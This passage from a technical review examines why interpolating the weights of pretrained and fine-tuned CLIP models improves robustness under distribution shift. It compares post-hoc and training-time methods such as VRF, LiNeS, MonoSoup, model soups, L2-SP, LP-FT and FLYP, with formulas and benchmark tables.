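One explanation for the gain looks at which features each model relies on. An invariant feature, such as an animal's shape, indicates the right class in any data. A spurious feature, such as the background, indicates it in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose that in the training data, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. The test image shows a brown dog on grass.

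| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

One model makes errors because of the background, and the other because of the fur. These cues favor different wrong answers, so averaging the models halves the effect of each cue, while the evidence from shape, which both models use, keeps its full effect.

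Lin and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model with three classes. Each feature adds one point to one class's score. Invariant features always add it to the right class. Spurious features do so in the reference data, but under shift each has probability p of adding its point to a class chosen at random, so each wrong class gets the point with probability p/3.

Consider a model that uses two invariant and three spurious features. The right class always has at least two points. For a wrong class to win, it needs all three spurious points, and the chance of this for either of the two wrong classes is 2(p/3)³. A tie occurs if one wrong class gets two of the points and the other gets the third, which has probability 6(p/3)³. With ties broken at random, the model's accuracy under shift is

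1 − 2(p/3)³ − 3(p/3)³ = 1 − 5p³/27

(The main text of the paper gives 1 − p³/9, but its proof and simulation agree with the formula here.) Now average this model with another that uses two different invariant features and three different spurious ones. The right class has at least four points, and a wrong class needs at least four of the six spurious points even to tie. The accuracy becomes

1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729

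At p = 0.9, a severe shift, each model is right 86.5% of the time and their average 97.3%.

The average can beat both models even when one is better than the other. In an example meant to resemble weight interpolation, the pretrained model uses two invariant and four spurious features, while the fine-tuned model uses one invariant and six spurious ones. The two share no features. Counting points at p = 0.9 gives accuracies under shift of 84% for the pretrained model, 65% for the fine-tuned model and 88% for the average. But if one model is much weaker, for example because it uses no invariant features, the average can do worse than the better model.

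The proof covers only this simplified setting, which assumes unlimited training data and features unrelated to one another. Every model in this setting is almost perfect on the reference data, so the theory cannot explain why averaging also improved accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

Lin and colleagues tested the idea on images of digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. In training, every patch's colour matched the digit, and in the test data each match failed with probability p. At p = 0.7, two small networks trained from different random starts scored 71% and 72%, and combining their outputs raised the score to 79%. Combining 16 networks gave 87%. When all the patches in an image had the same colour, leaving only one spurious feature to learn, combining networks gave no gain. This is good evidence that a variety of spurious features helps when averaging outputs. The experiment does not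 test weight averaging, because the networks had no shared starting point.

The evidence for real CLIP models is less direct, because nobody can list the features that a large network uses or reliably sort them into invariant and spurious ones. Heat maps of the image regions that affect each prediction suggest that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models use different features and that the averaged model uses more of them.

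The theory also suggests why averaging weights can do better under shift than averaging outputs. The simplified network has two layers whose weights multiply each other. After weight averaging, a feature that both models use is twice as strong in each layer as a feature that only one model uses, so it counts four times as much. With output averaging, it counts only twice as much. Weight averaging therefore helps more if the shared features are mostly invariant. In an example where the models share one feature of each kind, the difference is tiny, 94.8% against 94.6%.

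Lin and colleagues assume that real models share more of their invariant features than of their spurious ones, which they acknowledge is a conjecture. As indirect support, they report that for CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, weight averaging beat output averaging on the five ImageNet shifts. It had no advantage on four datasets of places, cars, textures and food, for which fine-tuning on ImageNet would have taught the model few relevant features.

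### When the fine-tuned model is too confident

Averaging scores gives more influence to the model with the larger scores. In Lin and colleagues' simplified setup, multiplying the fine-tuned model's scores by more than five means the pretrained model can only break ties. In the example where each model has two invariant and three spurious features, this scaling lowers the average's accuracy by more than 3 points at p = 0.9.

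Measurements on CLIP suggest that something similar happens in practice. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 was right on 37% of images but gave its chosen class a probability of over 70% on average. The zero-shot model's confidence was close to its accuracy. On images that only the zero-shot model got right, the fine-tuned model typically favoured its wrong answer more strongly than the zero-shot model favoured the right one. On some datasets, including ImageNet-R, the averaged model did worse than the better of the two originals on the images where exactly one of them was right. Its overall gain on those datasets came from images that both originals got wrong.

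This seems to contradict the finding that the zero-shot model is more confident under shift. But Wortsman and colleagues measured raw score margins after last-layer fine-tuning, while Lin and colleagues measured probabilities after end-to-end fine-tuning. The helpful pattern of confidence may therefore hold when only the last layer changes, but not when the whole network does. If so, the simplest explanation of the gain from averaging applies least well to end-to-end fine-tuned models, which gained the most.

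It is harder to show that overconfidence makes the averaged model less accurate. When Lin and colleagues scaled down the fine-tuned model's last layer before averaging, mean accuracy under shift stayed at 63.0%. Scaling down the whole fine-tuned network raised it to 64.1%, but they did this by giving the fine-tuned weights a share between 0.2 and 0.5 and picking the best value for each test set, which is the same as tuning α. Wortsman and colleagues got a mean accuracy of 63.9% on the same model by using the best α for each dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of confidence itself. Fine-tuning methods that reduce overconfidence before averaging give larger gains, but they also change the fine-tuned model in other ways.

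### Newer tests and other explanations

A fixed average favours the better model on an image when that model is also the more confident one. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (2024) tests whether setting the weights separately for each image works better. The method collects the training images that the fine-tuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong. For a new image, it measures the distance to this collection and uses it to set the weight of each model's output. The relative accuracy of the two models varied with this distance, and the per-image weights beat the fixed average by 3.6 points under shift and by 1.6 on the reference data. The two models therefore complement each other, but their confidence is only a rough guide to which one is right on a given image.

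A different line of theory ignores features and looks at distances between weights. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) shows for a simplified model that the best average has a smaller total error on the old and new tasks than either original. The basic reason is that squared distances grow slowly at first. Suppose that the error on each task is proportional to the squared distance from the best weights for that task, that the fine-tuned model has error A on the old task, and that the pretrained model has error B on the new one. The total error of the average is then

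α²A + (1−α)²B

The lowest value is AB/(A+B), at α = B/(A+B), and this is always less than both A and B. If A and B are equal, averaging halves the total error. On each task separately, though, one of the original models is still the best. This argument explains why averaging makes a good compromise, but not why the averaged CLIP model beat both originals on a single dataset. That would require the best weights for the dataset to lie between the two models, much as Neyshabur and colleagues conjectured about the centre of a basin.

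Other researchers split the error of an averaged model into bias, variance, covariance and locality, as *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* does. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) reviews work on averaging several fine-tuned models and still describes the reason averaging succeeds as unclear. According to *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026), researchers who recently analysed averaging agree that it succeeds by strengthening changes that are useful for the task and suppressing noisy ones. This explanation makes sense for several fine-tuned models, because their useful changes may be similar while their noise cancels out. It fits weight interpolation less well, because interpolating between a pretrained model and a single fine-tuned one multiplies every change to the weights, useful or not, by the same α.

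## Where does plain interpolation fall short, and what do other post-hoc methods change?

Plain interpolation uses a single α for every layer and every image. This works well for CLIP on ImageNet, where the pretrained model already performs well and α = 0.5 is close to the best value under shift. On other tasks, the pretrained model can be so weak that moving toward it lowers accuracy. Even on ImageNet, the α with the best reference accuracy is too large for the shifted data, and developers can't tell by how much without labelled shifted data. A single α also shrinks the useful and harmful parts of the update by the same factor. Other post-hoc methods each address one of these problems, and developers can combine some of them with interpolation.

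### When the pretrained model is poor at the task

Wortsman and colleagues tested interpolation on two tasks that zero-shot CLIP does badly, using CLIP ViT-L/14@336px fine-tuned end to end. FMoW contains satellite images, with a shift in both place and time, and the score under shift is the accuracy in the worst region. iWildCam contains photographs from camera traps (fixed cameras that record passing animals), and the shifted photographs come from other sites. Its score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The F1 for a species combines the share of the model's identifications of it that are right with the share of its animals that the model finds.

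| Test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, reference | 28.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| FMoW, shifted | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| iWildCam, reference | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam, shifted | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 46.4 |

At α = 0.5, interpolation gained 3.5 points under distribution shift on FMoW and 6.2 on iWildCam, although the pretrained model scored far below the fine-tuned one on both.

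*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* reports the opposite result for iWildCam, using the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16. It also covers DomainNet, where the models were trained on one kind of image, such as photographs or sketches, and tested on the other kinds. Each cell below gives the score before and after interpolation at α = 0.5.

| Fine-tuning | DomainNet, trained on photographs | DomainNet, trained on sketches | iWildCam, reference | iWildCam, shifted |
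|---|---|---|---|---|
| End to end | 60.2 → 68.9 | 62.4 → 75.2 | 46.5 → 38.6 | 36.4 → 31.1 |
| LoRA | 66.5 → 69.0 | 71.0 → 75.6 | 49.7 → 22.4 | 35.9 → 23.2 |
| Average of five models | 64.3 → 69.9 | 65.9 → 75.7 | 46.8 → 40.1 | 37.6 → 32.3 |
| Zero-shot, for comparison | 65.8 | 72.8 | 11.5 | 12.7 |

Zero-shot CLIP was about equally weak in both experiments (15.5 and 12.7), so a weak pretrained model cannot fully explain the conflict over iWildCam. The fine-tuned models' scores were also fairly close, at 39.9 and 36.4. Both experiments probably used the same metric too. The second paper labels the iWildCam score macro F1 in one table and micro F1 in another, but the zero-shot scores in the two tables are identical, so one label is probably a mistake.

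The results differ in how far the halfway model (α = 0.5) scores above the average of the two original models. It beats the better of the two only if this margin is more than half the gap between their scores. For ViT-B/16 on the ImageNet shifts, the original models scored 58.1% and 53.8%, so a margin of just over 2 points was enough. Both iWildCam experiments needed a margin of about 12 points. The larger network's halfway model scored 18 points above the average, but the smaller network's scored less than 7 points above it and so did not beat the better original model.

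This explains why a weak pretrained model makes α = 0.5 risky, but not why the larger network gained so much more. The experiments differed in both network size and fine-tuning details, and neither separates the effects of the two. The test on ViT-B/16 also used only α = 0.5. A value such as 0.8, which stays closer to the fine-tuned model, might have done less damage or even helped.

Fine-tuning can improve accuracy on wildlife photographs, depending on the training method. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) used images from 546 camera traps and started from a stronger model, BioCLIP 2, which they say can classify more than 800,000 species. They divided each trap's images into periods of about a month, fine-tuned on everything up to one period and tested on the next. On 20 traps, ordinary fine-tuning lowered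 average accuracy per species from 75.8% to 53.2%. At a typical trap, two species make up about 71% of the images, and others may not appear at all during a given period. Fine-tuning with LoRA and a loss that corrects for unequal class sizes raised accuracy to 82.2%.

On 50 more traps, this improved fine-tuning scored 79.8%, and interpolation raised the score to 83.2%. However, Jeon and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best test results, and describe the gains as an optimistic upper bound. A search over α that includes the fine-tuned model cannot do worse than that model, so some gain was almost guaranteed. Under the same favourable conditions, adding a constant to the scores of rare or absent species did slightly better, at 83.7%. Part of the gain from interpolation may therefore have come from correcting a simple bias against species missing from the training data.

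Developers can avoid relying on a weak pretrained model by averaging only fine-tuned ones. A model soup averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, usually with different settings. A uniform soup includes all of them. A greedy soup starts with the model that is most accurate on held-out data and adds others only if they do not lower that accuracy.

On iWildCam, averaging five fine-tuned models into a "soup" raised the shifted score from 36.4 to 37.6, whereas interpolating a single model with the pretrained one lowered it to 31.1. Interpolation did better on DomainNet. Averaged over four training domains, the soup scored 65.0% under shift, above a single fine-tuned model (61.5%) but below zero-shot CLIP (70.1%). The interpolated model beat zero-shot CLIP on both training domains in the table. Soups therefore suit tasks on which the pretrained model does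 poorly, and interpolation suits those on which it does well.

Soups can also work well on ImageNet, but they require several fine-tuned models. *Model soups* reports results for 70 CLIP ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned with different settings. The most accurate of them on ImageNet scored 80.4% there and 48.0% on average over the five shifts, while the best under shift scored 78.1% and 50.7%. The greedy soup scored 81.0% and 50.7%, matching or beating the best single model on each measure. The uniform soup scored 79.9% and 51.4%. A developer who has searched over many settings already has the models needed for a soup, but anyone who downloads a model usually gets only one.

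### Choosing α without shifted data

Both the largest CLIP model and ViT-B/16 did best under shift at a smaller α than on ImageNet. ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy peaks around α = 0.70, with 82.6% on ImageNet and 60.6% under shift. Its average accuracy under shift peaks at α = 0.40, with 80.5% on ImageNet and 63.5% under shift. When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the peaks are even further apart, at α = 0.90 for ImageNet and 0.35 for the shifts.

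Choosing α by accuracy on held-out reference data, as is usual for other settings, therefore gives a value too large for the shifted data. For ViT-B/16, raising α from the default of 0.5 to 0.70 increases accuracy by 0.9 points on ImageNet but lowers it by 2.4 points under shift. This supports the default, at least when the pretrained model is strong.

*Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* avoids a single α by using the per-image weights described earlier. The method, VRF, averages the two models' predicted probabilities and works in three steps:

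1. Before use, both models classify the training images. VRF collects the images that the fine-tuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong, and stores the fine-tuned encoder's vector for each. This is the zero-shot failure set.
2. For a new image x, the fine-tuned encoder computes a vector, and VRF measures its distance d(x) to the k-th nearest vector in the failure set. In the experiments, k was 0.1% of the size of the set. All vectors have length 1, so the distance is between 0 and 2.
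3. The fine-tuned model's share of the average is ω(x) = 1/(1 + exp((d(x) − a)/b)), and the zero-shot model gets the rest. The constants a and b come from a search on held-out reference data.

With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, the fine-tuned model's share is 73% for an image at a distance of 0.9 and 50% for one at 1.5. The idea is that the zero-shot model will probably fail on a new image that is close to many of its earlier failures.

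There is a theoretical argument for varying the share. Suppose that the two models make independent errors on an image, with variances V_ft for the fine-tuned model and V_zs for the zero-shot one. The variance of the combined error is then

ω²V_ft + (1−ω)²V_zs

which is smallest at ω = V_zs/(V_zs + V_ft). The model that is more reliable on that kind of image should have the larger share. Independence is a strong assumption for two versions of the same network, however, and VRF does not measure the variances. It uses the distance as a substitute.

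The next table compares VRF with fixed mixtures on CLIP ViT-B/16. The first four rows come from the VRF experiments, where all settings, including α, were chosen by accuracy on held-out reference data. The last two come from Wortsman and colleagues, whose fine-tuned model had almost the same accuracy (81.3% and 53.8%).

| Method | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 53.7 |
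| Average of outputs | 82.2 | 60.2 |
| Weight interpolation | 82.5 | 60.6 |
| VRF | 82.3 | 61.8 |
| Weight interpolation, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| Weight interpolation, α = 0.6 | 82.4 | 61.9 |

VRF beat a fixed average of outputs by 1.6 points under shift without losing accuracy on ImageNet. The 3.6-point gain mentioned earlier is on ImageNet, against an average tuned for the shifts; a caption in the paper swaps the two figures. VRF also beat weight interpolation by 1.2 points under shift when both were tuned on reference data. But plain interpolation at α = 0.6 nearly matches VRF on both ImageNet and the shifts, and the untuned default of 0.5 does better under shift. Much of VRF's advantage over interpolation therefore seems to come from the poor choice of α in the comparison.

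VRF did somewhat better on another shift, in which ViT-B/16 was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, a different collection of everyday images. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on STL-10 from 98.4% to 96.1%. Weight interpolation raised it back to 97.8%, and VRF to 98.4%, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 98.6%. However, VRF loses one of interpolation's main attractions, which is that it runs only one network on each image. VRF has to run two and also search the failure set.

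DaWin, a 2025 method, varies the mixture of weights instead of outputs. It runs both models on each unlabelled test image and calculates the entropy of each model's predicted probabilities, which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one class. The model with the lower entropy gets the larger share of the mixture. Building a new network for every image would be slow, so DaWin can group images that need similar mixtures and build one network per group. Unlike VRF, it needs no stored training examples, but it relies on confidence being a good sign of accuracy. That is doubtful for end-to-end fine-tuned CLIP, which Lin and colleagues found to be badly overconfident on ImageNet-A.

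### A different α for each layer

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, and fine-tuning may need to change some layers more than others. TPGM, short for trainable projected gradient method, gives each layer a limit γ on the distance between its final and pretrained weights. If fine-tuning has moved the layer from W₀ to W₁, the method replaces W₁ with

W₀ + min(1, γ/‖W₁ − W₀‖)(W₁ − W₀)

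where ‖W₁ − W₀‖ is the length of the update. An update of length 4 with a limit of 1 shrinks to a quarter of its size, which is interpolation with α = 0.25 in that layer. An update within its limit stays as it is. TPGM learns the limits by gradient descent on validation data. This avoids a search over dozens of separate values, but validation data from the reference distribution contain no direct information about the shift, just as when a developer uses them to choose a single α.

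LiNeS uses a simpler rule, in which the share of the update that a layer keeps increases steadily with depth. In a network with L blocks of layers, block ℓ keeps the share

α_ℓ = a + b(ℓ − 1)/(L − 1)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, LiNeS keeps 10% of the first block's update and all of the last block's. The reasoning is that early layers detect general features, which fine-tuning should preserve, while later layers are more specific to the task. LiNeS has only these two settings, but choosing them takes labelled data, and all layers within a block are scaled by the same amount.

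Model Stock sets the amount in each layer without labelled data, but it needs two fine-tuned models. For each layer, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the two models' updates, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The merged layer is

W₀ + [2c/(1 + c)] · (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2

If c = 0.5, for example, the layer keeps two thirds of the average update. If c = 0, it returns to the pretrained weights.

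A simple model of noise leads to this formula. Suppose that both updates have length 1 and consist of a shared, useful part plus separate random noise. The useful part then has squared length c, and each noise part has squared length 1 − c. Averaging the two updates halves the squared length of the noise, and multiplying the average by

c/(c + (1−c)/2) = 2c/(1+c)

brings it as close as possible to the useful part.

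In practice, Model Stock's performance depends heavily on which two models it combines. *Model soups need only one ingredient* tested all 2,415 pairs from the 70 ViT-B/32 models. Many of the merged models were worse than the better of their two originals on both ImageNet and the distribution shifts. Only a subset of pairs, whose updates pointed in similar directions, improved on both. A greedy soup that added models by this similarity performed about as well as the usual kind, which adds them by validation accuracy.

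### Different amounts for different directions

MonoSoup, the method that *Model soups need only one ingredient* introduces, works on a single fine-tuned model and treats parts of the update within each layer differently. Let Δ = W₁ − W₀ be the update of one layer, written as a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple matrices,

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each term detects one pattern, vᵢ, in the layer's input and adds a corresponding pattern, uᵢ, to its output. The singular value σᵢ is the term's strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. MonoSoup puts the first k terms into a strong part and the rest into a weak part.

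One version uses the smallest k whose terms account for at least 80% of the sum of the squared singular values. The other, automatic version sets k to roughly exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. This k is small if a few terms dominate and large if many terms have similar strength.

MonoSoup then multiplies the weak part by s and the strong part by 1 − s, where

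s = ρ + (1 − ρ)c, with ρ = (σₖ₊₁/σ₁)² and c = ‖weak part‖/‖Δ‖

Suppose a layer's singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their squares add to 22, and the first two account for 20, or 91%, so k = 2. Then ρ = 1/16 and c = √(2/22), or about 0.30, which gives s = 0.35. The strong terms keep 65% of their strength and the weak ones 35%, so the new values are 2.6, 1.3, 0.35 and 0.35. The update is now 63% of its original length.

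MonoSoup's two multipliers add up to 1, so both parts of the update shrink, as they do in ordinary interpolation. If both multipliers were 0.5, the result would be exactly weight interpolation at α = 0.5. A gain over the fine-tuned model could therefore come from the shrinking alone. The uneven treatment helps only if MonoSoup also beats interpolation with a single well-chosen α.

Removing the weak terms altogether would be simpler, and on 20 smaller image tasks, keeping just 5% of the terms gave about the same average accuracy as the full update. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, however, removing the weak terms reduced accuracy both on ImageNet and under distribution shift, even when the remaining terms held 95% of the total squared strength. Fine-tuning on a larger and more varied task apparently spreads useful changes over many weak terms.

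### How much these methods gain over a single α

The most direct comparison uses CLIP ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on ImageNet from the zero-shot model, with accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Fine-tuned models needed | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 78.1 | 46.7 |
| Weight interpolation | 1 | 78.8 | 52.5 |
| LiNeS, a = 0.1, b = 0.9 | 1 | 78.7 | 52.2 |
| LiNeS, a = b = 0.5 | 1 | 78.9 | 51.1 |
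| MonoSoup | 1 | 78.9 | 53.1 |
| Model Stock | 2 | 79.8 | 50.9 |
| Uniform soup | 48 | 79.7 | 52.0 |
| Greedy soup | 48 | 80.4 | 50.8 |

Plain interpolation provides most of the accuracy gain that more elaborate methods achieve under distribution shift. It gained 5.8 points, compared with 6.4 for MonoSoup. LiNeS did no better than interpolation with a single α. The methods that combine several fine-tuned models were 0.9 to 1.6 points more accurate than interpolation on ImageNet but 0.5 to 1.7 points less accurate under shift.

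MonoSoup's results are less favourable on four of the 70 models from the soup experiment. These were fine-tuned from CLIP with an already trained last layer, a model that scored 75.4% on ImageNet and 46.2% under shift. In this comparison, interpolation had the advantage of using labelled shifted data to choose the α with the best average under shift. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then the shift average.

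| Model | Fine-tuned | Interpolation | LiNeS | MonoSoup, 80% | MonoSoup, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under shift | 78.1 / 50.7 | 78.1 / 51.5 | 78.3 / 51.6 | 78.3 / 51.6 | 78.2 / 50.9 |
| Worst under shift | 76.5 / 36.7 | 77.1 / 45.2 | 78.1 / 41.3 | 78.6 / 44.2 | 78.0 / 42.8 |
| Best on ImageNet | 80.4 / 48.0 | 78.7 / 49.1 | 80.5 / 49.1 | 80.0 / 50.0 | 80.3 / 48.9 |
| Worst on ImageNet | 75.0 / 38.6 | 78.0 / 45.8 | 77.3 / 45.0 | 77.8 / 46.5 | 77.4 / 45.2 |

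Under shift, the automatic version of MonoSoup scored 0.2 to 2.4 points lower than interpolation on all four models. The version with the 80% threshold scored higher than interpolation on three of them, but by less than a point each time. MonoSoup's clearest advantage is on the model with the best ImageNet accuracy. There, interpolation gained 1.2 points under shift but lost 1.7 on ImageNet, while the automatic version gained 1.0 under shift and lost almost nothing on ImageNet. The automatic version also needed no labelled data, which interpolation needed to choose α.

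MonoSoup's gain depends on how much fine-tuning has reduced accuracy under distribution shift. It added at least 6 points under shift to the two weakest models in the table, but less than one point to the model that was already the most robust. On ConvNeXt-Small, which has a different architecture and had become more accurate under shift with fine-tuning, the automatic version added 0.2 points and the 80% version added 0.9.

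MonoSoup also improved Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, after fine-tuning on mathematics in English. Fine-tuning had lowered average accuracy on mathematics problems in eight languages from the pretrained model's 32.6% to 30.6%, and MonoSoup raised it to 33.8%. But these tests did not include interpolation with a single α, so it is unclear whether treating directions differently was necessary. The gains were smaller when the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts each layer's update to a few directions (here, eight) and so leaves few weak ones to adjust.

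### Combining two post-hoc methods

A developer can apply MonoSoup first and then interpolate between the result and the pretrained model. Interpolation multiplies the strong and weak parts of the update by the same α, so it changes the size of the update but keeps the balance MonoSoup set between the parts. Comparing this combination with plain interpolation, each over a range of α, tests MonoSoup better than the earlier comparisons did, because any difference between the two trade-off curves must come from the balance and not from the size of the update.

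Averaged over the 70 ViT-B/32 models, the combination gave a better trade-off curve than plain interpolation or LiNeS on each of the five shifts, so treating directions differently does add to interpolation. The result appears only as plotted curves, which makes the size of the gain hard to state exactly. In the comparison of models fine-tuned from zero-shot CLIP, MonoSoup beat interpolation by 0.6 points under shift and 0.1 on ImageNet. Many of the 70 models were also fine-tuned with poor settings, which left more damage to repair than there would be in a well-tuned model.

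The gains from soups and interpolation overlap much more. In the DomainNet experiment with ViT-B/16, averaging five fine-tuned models into a soup improved accuracy under shift by 4.1 points when the training data were photographs and by 3.5 when they were sketches. After both the soup and the single model were interpolated with the pretrained weights at α = 0.5, the soup was ahead by only 1.0 and 0.5 points, despite needing four extra training runs. On iWildCam, interpolation made both the soup and the single model worse.

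An exponential moving average of the weights during training can even turn out to be the same operation as interpolation. At each step t, this method updates a running average μ using the current weights θₜ and a decay rate r:

μₜ = rμₜ₋₁ + (1 − r)θₜ

If the running average starts at the pretrained weights θ₀, then after T steps it equals

μ_T = rᵀθ₀ + (1 − rᵀ)θ̄

where θ̄ is a weighted average of the weights from training alone. This is exactly weight interpolation between θ₀ and θ̄ with α = 1 − rᵀ. After 25,000 steps, a decay rate of 0.9999 corresponds to α = 0.92 and a rate of 0.99999 to α = 0.22.

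Wortsman and colleagues found that changing the decay rate of this kind of average moved the model along the same curve as ordinary interpolation, and that interpolating afterwards only moved it further along that curve. The extra robustness mentioned earlier came from interpolating a running average that leaves out the pretrained weights. That average improved accuracy on both ImageNet and the distribution shifts even before interpolation.

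## How do training-time methods preserve robustness?

Training-time methods limit the loss of robustness during fine-tuning. Each keeps some part of pretraining in place, such as the weights, the training loss or the model's outputs. The finished model runs no slower, but each new setting requires another training run.

### Keeping the weights close

The most direct method is L2-SP, which adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

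L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

L_task is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and ‖θ − θ₀‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the weights since pretraining. At each training step, the penalty pulls every weight back toward its pretrained value in proportion to how far it has moved. With λ = 0 this is plain fine-tuning, and a very large λ leaves the zero-shot model almost unchanged. Varying λ between these extremes traces a trade-off curve, as varying α does for interpolation.

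In the 2021 experiments on ViT-B/16, no penalty strength reached the interpolation curve, and only methods that average weights did. The pattern was similar when Wortsman and colleagues trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images.

*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and chose the interpolation coefficient α by accuracy on held-out ImageNet images. This tends to make α too large for shifted data, but interpolation still recovered twice as much accuracy under shift as L2-SP did.

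| Method | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 |
| L2-SP | 81.6 | 57.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning, then interpolation | 82.5 | 61.3 |

On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, L2-SP raised the score under distribution shift only slightly, from 35.0 to 35.3. Interpolation left it at 35.0, apparently because the fine-tuned model did best on the held-out data without interpolation.

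The L2-SP penalty can also help less than it does in this table. Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) found in *Lipsum-FT* that it added only about 0.3 points over plain fine-tuning on four ImageNet shifts, while a running average of the weights added 0.9. They also fine-tuned the same model on photographs from DomainNet and tested it on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. There, the penalty added less than 1 point and the running average more than 3. The penalty gained 3 points in one laboratory and 0.3 in another, which suggests that its strength matters a good deal. A strong penalty usually lowers accuracy on the reference data, so a developer who tunes λ on those data will tend to choose a weak one.

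### Changing the starting point or the loss

LP-FT, short for linear probing then fine-tuning, adds no penalty. It has two stages:

1. Freeze the encoder and train only the last layer.
2. Fine-tune the whole network, starting from that trained last layer.

Kumar and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, attributed its effect to what happens early in training. If the last layer starts from random weights, its first errors are large, and training changes the encoder to compensate. They argued that this distorts the encoder's features for the reference data but changes features for unfamiliar data less, so the two sets of features no longer fit the same last layer. Starting from a trained last layer makes the early errors smaller, so training changes the encoder less.

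LP-FT helped CLIP, even though CLIP should need it less than most models because its caption vectors already provide a working last layer. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, LP-FT scored 81.8% on ImageNet and 60.5% under shift. The score under shift was almost 6 points higher than that of plain fine-tuning that started from the caption vectors.

The explanation for why LP-FT works has less support than the method itself. Nam and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved CLIP's image vectors on DomainNet. The theory predicts that the vectors move more on the reference data, but they moved more on the shifted data. They point out that the theory assumes a linear network and shifted data that share no directions with the reference data, neither of which describes CLIP. It is therefore unclear why LP-FT works on CLIP.

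FLYP, the method that Goyal and colleagues propose, keeps CLIP's original training loss instead of switching to cross-entropy. For each labelled image in a batch, it picks a caption at random from a set of templates for that class, such as "a photo of a small dog". This turns B labelled images into B image-text pairs. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between image i and caption j, which is the inner product of their vectors after scaling both to length 1. The loss is

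L = −Σᵢ ln[exp(sᵢᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)] − Σᵢ ln[exp(sᵢᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ)]

The first sum trains the model to pick the right caption for each image, and the second trains it to pick the right image for each caption. Training updates both encoders. To classify a new image, the model compares it with class captions, as the zero-shot model does.

FLYP scored 82.6% on ImageNet and 60.2% under shift. That is better than plain fine-tuning on both, and about level with LP-FT under shift. Goyal and colleagues then removed one feature of the method at a time to find out which one mattered:

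- Training both encoders with cross-entropy instead was much worse on ImageNet. On iWildCam it cost 2 points on the reference data and 0.6 under shift.
- Freezing the text encoder also hurt, by 2.5 and 1.3 points on iWildCam.
- Using a single caption template instead of 80 made no difference on ImageNet.
- Correcting an apparent flaw in the loss made the results worse.

The loss is flawed because it pushes an image away from captions that describe it correctly when other images in the batch belong to the same class. In a task with two equally common classes, about half the other captions in the batch correctly describe a given image. Yet removing the terms that push the image away from these captions lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on PatchCamelyon, a dataset of tissue images used to test tumour detection. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the match with pretraining is itself what helps,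 but they base this on ruling out other explanations and do not establish why it helps.

### Keeping the outputs close

A penalty can act on what the model computes instead of on its weights. In static self-distillation, the pretrained model serves as a fixed teacher, and the model in training is its student. The loss is

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λD(f(x; θ₀), f(x; θ))

where f(x; θ) stands for the class probabilities that weights θ give for image x, and D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The weights may move any distance as long as the outputs stay similar.

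The teacher's probabilities contain more information than a label. For a photo of a husky, the teacher might give 70% to husky, 25% to malamute and almost nothing to minivan. Distillation preserves the knowledge that huskies look more like malamutes than like minivans, which ordinary training on the label "husky" can discard. But the teacher is often wrong, since zero-shot ViT-B/16 misclassifies almost a third of ImageNet, so training the student requires balancing those mistakes against the correct labels.

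Static self-distillation compares the two models only on the new task's classes and training images. Several later methods extend the comparison beyond these.

Lipsum-FT widens it on the text side. At each training step it generates M random texts by drawing tokens, the word fragments that a text encoder reads, from CLIP's vocabulary. The texts mean nothing, much like the "lorem ipsum" filler that printers use. The method then penalises changes in how strongly each image matches them:

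R(θ) = (1/2M) Σₘ (⟨g(x; θ), h(tₘ)⟩ − ⟨g(x; θ₀), h(tₘ)⟩)²

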